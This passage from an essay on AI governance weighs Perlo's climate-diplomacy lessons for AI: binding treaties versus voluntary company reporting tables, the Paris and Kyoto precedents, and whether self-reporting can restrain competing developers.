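Perlo (2025), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws a different lesson from climate diplomacy. In *After Paris*, written days after the Paris AI summit, Perlo noted that governments had needed 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, a "meager pact" with non-binding emission cuts. Perlo argued that the same approach would fail again with AI, which develops much faster than international institutions can act. Perlo wanted governments to start serious talks on binding, enforceable agreements at the next summit, and to have a draft ready in case severe risks became real.

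The dates support this criticism, since the first climate reports were due nine years after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. An AI cycle launched in Geneva in 2027 and following the same schedule would produce its first reports in 2036.

But most of that time went to negotiations among nearly 200 governments. The OECD tested and launched its questionnaire in well under a year. Twenty companies could fill in a simple table before the Geneva summit if they wanted to, and improve it every six months.

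Perlo's demand for binding limits is harder to assess. The declaration that 86 countries signed at the New Delhi summit contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Perlo's account of climate diplomacy also shows that a binding treaty can fail. Governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol only two years after their first climate conference, but the United States never ratified it, partly because it did not oblige China to cut emissions. Perlo concludes that negotiators should pay more attention to domestic politics. An AI treaty would face the same obstacle, since the White House has already rejected centralised oversight.

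Reporting could also make a treaty easier to write. Suppose governments wanted to limit AI research to three times its speed before AI began to help. They would have to agree on a baseline, a way to measure progress and a reviewer with access to unreleased models. Companies and reviewers could work out much of that while filling in rows like the one above.

However, none of this shows that reports would restrain a company determined to go ahead. Philippe concluded from the record of earlier agreements that voluntary initiatives and self-reporting are not enough to secure compliance or participation, especially where some can benefit from others' restraint. AI developers can, because a company that slows down bears the disadvantage alone while its competitors share the benefit. Perlo's point about weakness is therefore stronger than the one about speed. Legislators in California and the EU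 could address part of the weakness without a treaty by requiring the same table by law.
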